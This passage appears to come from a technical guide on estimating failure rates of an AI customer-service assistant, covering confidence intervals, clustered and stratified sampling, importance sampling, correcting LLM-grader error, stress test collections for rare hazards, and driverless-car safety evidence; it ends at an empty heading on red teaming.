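Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 51 failures in 1,000 conversations, the shop's estimate is 5.1%, the standard error is 0.70 percentage points, and the interval runs from 3.7% to 6.5%. In a week of 10,000 conversations, the shop should expect between roughly 370 and 650 failures. To halve the width of the interval, the shop would have to grade 4,000 conversations.

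The size of the population has little effect on the precision of the estimate. For a sample of 1,000 conversations from a list of 40,000, the margin of error for that list is about 1% smaller than the formula gives. This reduction doesn't apply to a forecast, because next month's conversations aren't on the list.

An AI system may answer the same message differently each time, so some of the variation in test results comes from the answers and some from the choice of cases. Testers can reduce the variation from the answers by running each case several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third compared with one run, and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs reduces it by more than two thirds. Five runs of 200 conversations don't count as 1,000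 independent cases. Miller advises against making scores steadier by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because this changes the system under test.

To compare two versions, the shop should run both on the same conversations and analyse the difference case by case. Suppose their true failure rates are 5.1% and 4.4%, a difference of 0.7 points. With separate samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is 0.95 points. If both versions face the same 1,000 conversations and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.67 points. The shop would still need about 3,600 shared conversations for a 50% chance that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. With separate samples, it would need about 7,100 for each version.

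The plus-or-minus formula is unreliable for small samples because it relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent cases follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. If a system makes no mistakes on the test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the failure rate. Bootstrapping has the same fault, since resampling a set without failures never produces a failure.

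For small samples they recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The shop's random sample of 1,000 contains about ten danger reports. If the assistant mishandles three of them, the usual interval runs from 2% to 58% and the Wilson interval from 11% to 60%. Both are too wide to be very useful, but the usual one also wrongly includes failure rates as low as 2%.

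### Cases that come in groups

If the shop samples customers and includes all of each customer's conversations, the cases come in clusters. An assistant that misunderstands a customer's first message about a lost parcel will probably misunderstand the second, so the sample contains less information than the same number of conversations drawn independently.

Miller's correction starts from the ordinary standard error. For every pair of cases in the same cluster, it multiplies the two cases' distances from the average score. It adds up these products, divides the sum by *n*², adds the result to the squared standard error and takes the square root:

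SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two different cases from one cluster, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If cases in a cluster tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent questions would (9,622/3.05²). The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same 250 math questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

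For clusters of equal size *m*, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between two cases in the same cluster. If the shop draws 250 customers with four conversations each and *ρ* is 0.5, its standard error rises from 0.70 to 1.10 points. The correction needs a fair number of clusters to be reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals also missed the true value too often when there was little data, and a Bayesian model of the clusters did better.

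### When the test finds no failures

Suppose the assistant handles all *n* cases correctly. If its true failure rate is *π*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *π*)ⁿ = 0.05. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* shows for small medical trials, the solution is

*π* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

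For more than about 30 cases this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Independent cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the shop would need about three million conversations without a failure, which is almost six years of its traffic. The system's true failure rate would also have to be well below that limit for such a result to be likely. If the true rate were one in two million, three million conversations would contain 1.5 failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 22%. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

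Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no one in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. For the shop, 200 randomly drawn danger reports without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate for danger reports at 1.5%, regardless of the results in other conversations. The article also warns that companies using 3/*n* to label the frequency of a side effect can make it look more common than it is. The rule gives the highest rate compatible with the data, and the true rate may be far lower.

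*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they checked for harm. Thorough checking matters just as much for an AI system, because a grader who doesn't know that a refund went to the wrong account will record no failure.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

Testers can get more rare cases into a sample by dividing the population into strata and drawing a separate random sample from each.

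Suppose a service handles a million cases a month. Of these, 98% are routine and fail 1% of the time, while 2% are of a rare kind and fail 20% of the time. The true failure rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38%.

The testers draw 500 cases from each group and find, on average, 5 failures among the routine cases and 100 among the rare ones. The unweighted failure rate is 105/1,000 = 10.5%, almost eight times too high. To correct it, they weight each case by the inverse of its inclusion probability. They drew 500 of 980,000 routine cases, so each one stands for 1,960 cases. They drew 500 of 20,000 rare cases, so each of those stands for 40. The estimated number of failures is

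5 × 1,960 + 100 × 40 = 13,800

out of a million, or 1.38%. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which in general form is (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ. *N* is the size of the population, *y*ᵢ is 1 if case *i* failed and 0 otherwise, and *π*ᵢ is its inclusion probability.

The standard error of a stratified estimate combines those of the strata, weighted by their population shares *W*:

SE = √(*W*₁² × SE₁² + *W*₂² × SE₂²)

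The standard errors are 0.445 points for the routine group and 1.79 for the rare group, so the overall standard error is √((0.98 × 0.445)² + (0.02 × 1.79)²) = 0.44 points. The table compares this design with other ways of allocating 1,000 cases.

| Design | Routine cases | Rare cases | Overall SE, in points | SE for the rare group, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 980 | about 20 | 0.37 | 8.9 |
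| Proportional strata | 980 | 20 | 0.36 | 8.9 |
| Neyman allocation | 924 | 76 | 0.33 | 4.6 |
| Equal strata | 500 | 500 | 0.44 | 1.8 |

If the testers sample equal numbers of cases from each stratum, they can estimate the failure rate in the rare group five times as precisely as with a simple random sample. They estimate the overall rate somewhat less precisely, because the sample contains half as many routine cases, which account for 71% of all failures.

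Neyman allocation minimises the overall standard error by giving each stratum a sample proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a failure rate of *p*. The testers have to guess these standard deviations before grading anything. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues warn in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that wrong guesses can make the result less precise than a simple random sample. Proportional allocation needs no guesses and, with reasonably large strata, is at least as precise as simple random sampling.

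Stratification helps more when the strata separate failures from successes more clearly. Fogliato and colleagues estimated an image classifier's accuracy by grouping images into strata according to the classifier's confidence. Compared with simple random sampling, this made the estimate about ten times as efficient on one set of images and five times as efficient on another, but did not help on a third. In the table above, proportional stratification reduces the standard error by less than 3%, because most cases succeed even in the rare group.

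The weights work because the testers know every case's inclusion probability. If a tester instead reads through the logs and picks 500 conversations that look dangerous, the inclusion probabilities are unknown for the selected conversations and zero for those that looked harmless. No weighting of the selected conversations can represent the ones that had no chance of selection. The tester may find more failures than they would in a random sample, but can't use them to estimate the failure rate across all the conversations.

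An estimate can include hand-picked conversations if they come from the listed population. The shop treats the 500 hand-picked conversations as a separate stratum, grades all of them, and draws a random sample from the other 39,500. Each hand-picked conversation then has an inclusion probability of 1 and represents only itself. This doesn't work for conversations the testers wrote, because those aren't part of the population.

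The shop can also use inverse weights to handle clusters. It draws customers at random and keeps one random conversation from each. If a customer had four conversations, each was a quarter as likely to be kept as a customer's only conversation would be, so the one kept counts four times.

### Choosing cases by their predicted risk

In importance sampling, every case can have its own selection probability. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in the population and *Q*(*x*) the probability with which the tester draws it. The estimate is the average of

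*f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

over the cases drawn, where *f*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that the tester made ten times as likely to appear counts for a tenth. The ideal *Q* would draw nothing but failures, but a tester who knew where all the failures were would have no need of a sample.

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes a simple random sample of about ten million cases. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that language models' failures are often concentrated in a few inputs. They replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with blanks and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. On one problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

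To find these concentrations, their method first draws versions of a problem at random and records which ones the model fails. It then raises the probability of the names and numbers that occurred in the failures and draws again, repeating this until *Q* settles. Finally, it draws the final sample and weights the results. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many model runs for equal precision. The method also distinguished models that look alike on ordinary tests. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

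Most of the failure rates measured this precisely were between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the experiments did not reach the 99.999% reliability in the paper's title. They also excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures to check the method against. The population was artificial, because the versions of each problem were made by filling in blanks and were all equally likely. Customers don't word their requests that way, so the shop would need some other way to predict risk, such as the assistant's own confidence.

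The estimate is unbiased only if *Q* can draw every case that can fail. Kim and colleagues therefore mix some draws from the original distribution into *Q*. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no case can have a weight above ten. When failures are very rare, even a valid *Q* may not draw any. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest failures, so the estimated rate is zero.

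That paper instead breaks the probability into a chain of less rare steps. If one case in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through six levels, the final rate is one in a million, but the tester never has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to half-written answers. The method lets the model write normally, pauses at intervals, and gives more of the remaining budget to the answers that seem likely to fail. It judges this using signals from inside the model, so customers who can reach the model only through a website can't use the method.

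### Combining strata with importance sampling

A tester can also divide the population into strata and favour risky cases within each one. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this on six datasets, for companies that want to monitor a classifier after release but can check only a few of its decisions. They drew cases from each stratum in proportion to its size. Within a stratum, a case's chance of selection depended on a risk score, usually calculated from the classifier's own uncertainty.

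The table gives each method's efficiency relative to simple random sampling. A value of 9 means that checking 100 cases chosen by that method gives about the same precision as checking 900 chosen by simple random sampling.

| Dataset | Cases checked | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
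| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Amazon's internal data | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Amazon's internal data | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

On the breast cancer data, the risk score was so poor that importance sampling did worse than drawing at random, but adding strata more than made up for this. In the last two rows, importance sampling alone did slightly better than the combined method, though within the margin of error. On a second dataset of digits with 80 checked cases, its advantage was clearer, at 3.44 to 2.20. The combined method has to give each stratum its proportional share of the sample, so it can't concentrate on the riskiest strata. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combined method does better only when removing the differences between strata helps more than this restriction hurts.

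The large gains came from classifiers with low error rates (0.99% on MNIST and 0.44% on the internal data), where simple random sampling wastes the most effort. A new user will probably see smaller gains, because the table shows selected settings from a larger set of trials, and a company that has not yet checked any cases can't know which strata and risk score will work best.

### Methods that find failures and methods that estimate their rate

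*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on image classifiers to test whether a sample that favours risky cases can both find many failures and estimate their rate. Simple random samples of 200 pictures of handwritten digits contained 14.6 failures on average. DeepEST, which searches for more failures near those it has already detected, found 80.5 but estimated the failure rate less accurately than most of the other methods.

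Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella repeated the comparison in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (June 2026), using 17 language models trained as code classifiers to recognise duplicate code, security flaws or postponed maintenance. They tried 13 sampling methods, including six that were new to this kind of testing, and ran each one 30 times. Since they knew the right answer for every case, they could score each method on both the failures it found and how far its estimate was from the true failure rate.

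The table shows results for samples of 200 cases, with the model's confidence as the measure of risk. The error is the typical difference between the estimated and true failure rates, in percentage points.

| Method | Duplicate code: error | Duplicate code: failures found | Security flaws: error | Security flaws: failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2.5 | 41 | 3.4 | 77 |
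| KCenterHT (strata spread evenly over the range of risk) | 1.9 | 42 | 3.1 | 76 |
| SUPS (chance of selection proportional to risk) | 2.6 | 44 | 3.7 | 83 |
| DeepEST | 5.6 | 76 | 8.5 | 95 |
| RHC (risk-weighted draws without repeats) | 9.1 | 83 | 12.5 | 92 |

KCenterHT was the best estimator but found hardly more failures than chance. DeepEST and RHC found many more failures, but their estimates had two to four times the error of a simple random sample. This agrees with the earlier result for images. However, simple random sampling was among the better estimators for images, but did worse than the new stratified methods for code.

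The large errors occur mainly because the risk measure is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model fails on a case it was very confident about, and that case had only a fiftieth of the average chance of selection. The failure then counts as much as 50 ordinary ones, so in a sample of 200 it adds 25 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Guerriero and colleagues saw such jumps in one of their methods whenever it selected a case that the model had confidently got wrong. When the sample includes no such case, the estimate is usually too low.

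Most of the models in the replication failed on at least a quarter of their cases, so even a random sample contained plenty of failures. The results are therefore weak evidence about systems that fail once in a thousand cases, where the trade-off could be different. The replication also covers only classification and uses benchmark data in place of data from real use. It is safer for the shop to search for failures in the development set and to estimate the failure rate from a separate sample with simple strata, such as the four kinds of conversation.

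### Errors by the grader

All the formulas so far assume that the grader is always right. Companies often have a language model do the grading, because staff can't read a million conversations. Such a grader has two error rates that matter. Its sensitivity *s* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate *a* is the share of good conversations that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is *p*, the expected flagged rate is

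*f* = *s* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a grader flags 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good conversations. At the shop's failure rate of 5.1%, it flags 4.7% of conversations, which is close enough for planning. But for a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, the flagged rate is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1% × 99.99% = 0.109%, or 11 times the true rate. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 real failures and about 1,000 good conversations. If a new version of the assistant failed twice as often, the number of flags would rise by only 8%, from about 1,090 to 1,180.

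Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical statisticians have used since 1978. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

To estimate *s* and *a*, people grade a calibration set of conversations that the automatic grader has also graded. The calibration set may contain a larger share of failures than real use does, as long as the grader's two error rates are the same in both. The uncertainty of the corrected rate then has three sources:

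SE² = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *a*)²

Here *n* is the number of conversations graded automatically, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of good and failed conversations in the calibration set. Increasing *n* shrinks only the first term.

A more ordinary grader might have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, measured on a calibration set of 500 good and 100 failed conversations. If the failure rate is 5.1% and the grader scores 10,000 conversations, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. Grading a million conversations would reduce it only to 0.70, the same as if staff had graded 1,000 random conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when the calibration set is small.

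For rare failures, the correction requires an impractical amount of human grading. In the example with one failure in 10,000, the shop must subtract a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from a flagged rate of 0.109%. If it overestimated the false-alarm rate as 0.11%, the corrected failure rate would be negative. Staff would have to grade about 100,000 good conversations to reduce the standard error of the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percentage points, and that error would still be as large as the failure rate they want to measure.

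Staff can save work by checking only the 1,090 flagged conversations instead of all million. This would confirm the 90 real failures and remove false alarms from the count. But the 10 failures that the grader missed would remain among the almost 999,000 unflagged conversations. A random check of 1,000 of these would almost certainly find no failures. By the rule of three, that result would show only that fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged conversations, or about 3,000, are failures.

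The shop can instead estimate how many failures the grader missed by running it on failures staff already know about. If it catches 90% of those, the 90 confirmed failures suggest a total of about 100. This assumes the known failures are as easy to spot as the unknown ones. If the shop knows about them only because customers complained, they are probably easier to spot, which would make the true total higher.

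## Building a stress collection for rare and serious conditions

Some of the shop's most dangerous conversations are too rare for random sampling to find reliably. Suppose one customer in 10,000 writes while a battery is burning in their home. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a message. The shop would have to grade a million conversations, about two years of traffic, to expect a hundred such messages. A wrong answer could lead to a death, so the shop has to collect or write these cases itself.

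The shop needs a stress collection when failure would cause serious harm and the condition is too rare for a random sample of practical size to include enough cases. If a condition is rare but harmless, such as a customer writing a parcel query in verse, the shop can ignore it. If a condition is dangerous but less rare, the shop can sample that stratum more heavily. For example, four weeks of logs contain about 400 danger reports, and the shop can draw 200 of them at random. Battery fires still need a stress collection, because only about four of the 400 reports would involve one.

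### Turning hazards into testable conditions

The shop should first list how its assistant could cause or worsen serious harm. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) recommends involving people with different perspectives and ranking possible failures by their severity in the setting where the system will run. For a self-driving car, misclassifying a can on the street is much less serious than misclassifying a pedestrian.

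They also recommend testing the model together with the components around it, because errors can compound in ways that separate tests don't reveal. The UN's draft guidance on driverless vehicles, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), explains how these systems must perform under the rules in normal, critical and failure situations. The shop's list should likewise include ordinary breakdowns at bad moments, such as a database that stops responding during a danger report.

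Each hazard then needs a condition that a tester can recognise without seeing the assistant's reply. "The assistant misunderstands a report of a fire" is a failure, not a condition, and the failure rate among such cases would be 100% by definition. "The customer describes smoke coming from a battery" is a usable condition. Here are four possible entries:

| Hazard | Testable condition | The assistant passes if it |
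|---|---|---|
| Battery fire | The customer describes smoke, swelling or extreme heat | Alerts the danger team at once and never suggests further use |
| Poisoning | The customer says a child may have swallowed a button battery | Tells the customer to get emergency medical help |
| Refund fraud | Someone who fails the identity check wants a refund sent to a new card | Issues no refund |
| Tool failure | The order database stops responding during a danger report | Alerts the danger team without waiting for the order number |

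### Finding and writing the cases

Past incidents are the most realistic source of cases. The shop can look through complaints, telephone notes and recall notices, including those of other sellers. Incidents cover only what has already gone wrong and been noticed, so the shop should also ask experts, such as a fire officer or a fraud investigator, to write cases. But *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) warns that expert-written tests can lean towards problems that specialists already study a great deal.

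Software testers also test boundary values, which lie at or just either side of a limit. The assistant may refund up to £50, so the shop should try £49.99, £50 and £50.01, as well as two refunds of £30 on the same order. The shop can vary wording in the same way, from a charger that "feels warm" to one that is too hot to touch. Cases on the harmless side of the line are useful because an assistant that treats every warm charger as a fire would pass a test containing only fires.

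Simulation lets the shop test dangerous actions safely. Staff or a language model can play the customer, and a copy of the refund system can record payments without making them. Simulated people may behave differently from real ones. In the medical chatbot trial, for example, the simulated patients did not have the difficulties that real patients had.

A program can also search for failures automatically. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to cause a simulated self-driving car to crash. Every tenth of a second, the network chose one of 33 actions for each of the eight vehicles nearest the car. It received a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise.

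Crashes were so rare that the network learned almost nothing from ordinary training. Feng and colleagues then removed the moments with no immediate danger of a crash, which made up 99.3% of the data, and the network learned to cause crashes. In one crash, the car being tested swerved away from a vehicle that cut in, and hit another vehicle beside it. In another, three vehicles boxed the car in. A developer can learn from such crashes what the car handles badly, but not how often it will crash in real traffic.

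### Checking realism and setting a pass criterion

Automated search can produce cases that would never occur in use. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) describes a method for testing image classifiers that uses the data distribution to choose starting images and to keep the altered versions realistic. The method assumes that inputs in use have the same distribution as the training data. That isn't true for the shop, where danger reports make up a fifth of the training examples but only a hundredth of conversations. Even with the right distribution, a strict filter for likely cases could remove the rare ones that the collection is meant to cover.

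The shop can instead ask staff who deal with customers whether someone could plausibly send each message. Staff should decide before the assistant runs on the cases, because they may find a case more far-fetched once they know the assistant failed on it. For deliberate attacks, they should ask only whether an attacker could send the message through the website, since a fraudster can type strings that no ordinary customer would write.

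The shop also needs to set its pass criteria before it sees any results, both for single cases, as in the last column of the table, and for the whole collection. It might allow no failures in 300 cases. If the cases are independent and fairly drawn, 300 passes would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate under the condition is below 1%, by the rule of three. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would meet this strict criterion only 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). If the shop would accept such an assistant, it should plan from the start to use more cases and allow a few failures.

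### What a pass rate means

Suppose the assistant fails on 40 of 200 stress cases. This 20% failure rate describes only the collection, because it depends on how the testers wrote the messages. Vaguer messages might have raised it to 35%, and clearer ones might have lowered it to 10%. Bowman and Dahl mention an extreme example in a footnote. If a model makes any errors, anyone can build a test entirely from them, and the model would get every item wrong, however good it was.

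The 20% is an estimate of the conditional failure rate only if the testers sampled fairly among the cases that meet the condition. They could do this for battery fires by collecting every message about one from several years of logs and using all of them or a random selection. They can't estimate the rate from messages they wrote themselves, because nobody knows how likely a real customer is to send each one. So the shop should record where every case came from and calculate the conditional rate from only the fairly sampled cases.

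Testers usually look for hard cases, so the failure rate on their cases is probably higher than the true conditional rate. But it can also be too low, because staff writing calmly may use complete sentences and the product's correct name, while a frightened customer types half a sentence and doesn't mention the battery.

### From a conditional rate to failures per day

To convert a conditional failure rate into a number of failures, the tester needs the exposure, which is the share of uses that meet the condition:

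failures per day = uses per day × exposure × conditional failure rate

Take a service with 10 million uses a day that fails on 20% of cases under some dangerous condition:

| Exposure | Uses that meet the condition, per day | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 2 |

A 20% failure rate on stress cases implies 200 failures a day if the condition occurs 1,000 times a day, but only two if it occurs 10 times a day. If the 20% comes from 40 failures in 200 fairly drawn cases, its 95% interval runs from about 15% to 26%. The failure rate is therefore uncertain by less than a factor of two, while how often the condition occurs is uncertain by a factor of 100. A better count of those occurrences would greatly improve the forecast of daily failures, whereas testing another thousand stress cases would barely help.

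Measuring exposure only requires recognising the condition, not judging the system's answers. If the condition occurs in one in a million uses, a day's logs contain about ten cases. A count of ten is compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18 a day, but a month's logs would contain about 300 cases and give a much more precise estimate. An automatic detector would need a tiny false-alarm rate, as an automatic grader does for rare failures. A product that hasn't launched has no logs, so its makers have to work with a range like the one in the table.

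The formula treats exposure as independent of the system's weaknesses. This is reasonable for battery fires but not for deliberate attacks such as fraud, because a fraudster chooses words to defeat the assistant. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a fraudster who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Others may then copy the wording that worked, which raises both exposure and the conditional failure rate. For deliberate attacks, figures from before release are therefore a weak guide to what happens afterwards.

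### Driving as an engineering case

Developers of self-driving cars can measure exposure in miles and compare failure rates with those of human drivers. In the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel in ordinary traffic to show that they match or beat the human figures. The times in brackets are for a fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at an average of 25 miles per hour.

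| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
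| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The first row is the rule of three applied to miles. For the second row, a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The mileage in the third row gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles.

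Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommend adding methods such as simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies, and expect some uncertainty to remain even then.

Feng and colleagues developed accelerated testing that still estimates the ordinary crash rate. They first built a simulation of natural traffic from recorded driving. In the test, the surrounding vehicles drive naturally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous move, with a probability learned by a neural network. Importance-sampling weights then correct for the added danger. If the only unnatural move is a cut-in that is 1,000 times as likely in the test as in natural traffic, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. If there are several such moves, their weights are multiplied together.

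In a simulation of 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one in 300 accelerated tests, compared with one in 6.3 million tests in natural traffic. Using the raw accelerated result as a forecast would therefore overstate the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000. After the accelerated results were weighted, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment, and they also agreed for separate types of crash. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 accelerated tests, compared with 190 million tests in natural traffic.

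The researchers also drove a real car on two closed tracks, with virtual vehicles added around it. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million tests on each.

A test that produces many crashes can still misestimate the crash rate. In one variant, the network learned from data generated by its own current behaviour. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed pattern of behaviour.

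The method varies only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. The simulation does not include ice, fog or broken traffic lights, so the estimate leaves out crashes they would cause. Feng and colleagues suggest adding conditions such as weather, which would require large amounts of data on how often each occurs.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials. They must also show that their virtual tests are credible and that the system drives at least as well as a competent person, and they must keep monitoring it after release.

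When the rules were still in draft, the co-chair of the group that wrote them explained that they rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on three other things. GlobalAutoRegs lists these as the company's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Manufacturers can therefore choose their own tests, but someone has to judge whether their criteria were demanding enough.

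Ordinary driving has since produced the kind of evidence that was out of reach in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, either carrying passengers or on the way to pick them up. Waymo reports on its safety page that these miles included about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. This many miles is enough for the comparison because such crashes are roughly 20 times as frequent as deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

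Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, so the result applies to that deployment distribution. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo calls the mileage record retrospective and uses a safety case to decide whether its system is ready, because a company can't collect millions of driverless miles before it lets the cars drive without a person.

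### The dispute over adversarial test sets

Researchers disagree about how much of a system's assessment should rest on difficult cases. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the usual average score hides severe failures because it treats all cases, contexts and errors as equal. In a test of stop-sign recognition, for example, a missed sign counts the same whether or not there are pedestrians in the picture. Mistaking a person for an animal counts no more than mistaking a cat for a dog. A system with 99% accuracy can therefore have a severe fault in the remaining 1%. Their paper contains no experiments, but the shop's figures support the argument: its second assistant had a lower overall failure rate but mishandled nearly half of all danger reports.

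Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial collection, in which people or programs produce candidate test items and keep the ones that a chosen model gets wrong. Some researchers adopted this method because language models had, by 2021, outscored people on several well-known benchmarks but still failed simple tests of the same skills. Meta AI (2020) argued that adversarial collection measures a model's strength better than a fixed benchmark, because a system that is harder to fool must understand language better.

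Bowman and Dahl reply that items a current model fails on are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. A new model can score well on such items by making fewer errors than the model used to select them, or just by making different ones. This happened with the 100 failed returns, which made the shop's new version look far better than it was. Developers could exploit this by avoiding the selecting model's training data, so that their own model shares fewer of its mistakes.

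They also object that keeping only the current assistant's failures can leave gaps in coverage. Suppose the shop's assistant handles danger reports well in English and badly in Polish. If the shop keeps only the reports that this assistant mishandles, nearly all of them will be in Polish. The next version could then lose its ability to handle English reports, and its stress test score would hardly change.

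The two papers are compatible because they are about different uses of a test. Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to show which of two models is generally better at a language task. They ask for benchmarks that are harder, larger or both, and they accept collections that diagnose specific types of failure. They also suggest occasional competitions that compare several systems by how hard it is to find valid cases that each one gets wrong, which avoids favouring any one of them. Rostamzadeh and colleagues want to know whether one system is safe enough for one use, which a general ranking can't show.

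The shop can satisfy both by filling its protected stress collection with cases that meet a dangerous condition, whether or not the current assistant fails on them. Known failures belong in the development set, where developers use them to fix the assistant.

### What red teaming can prove

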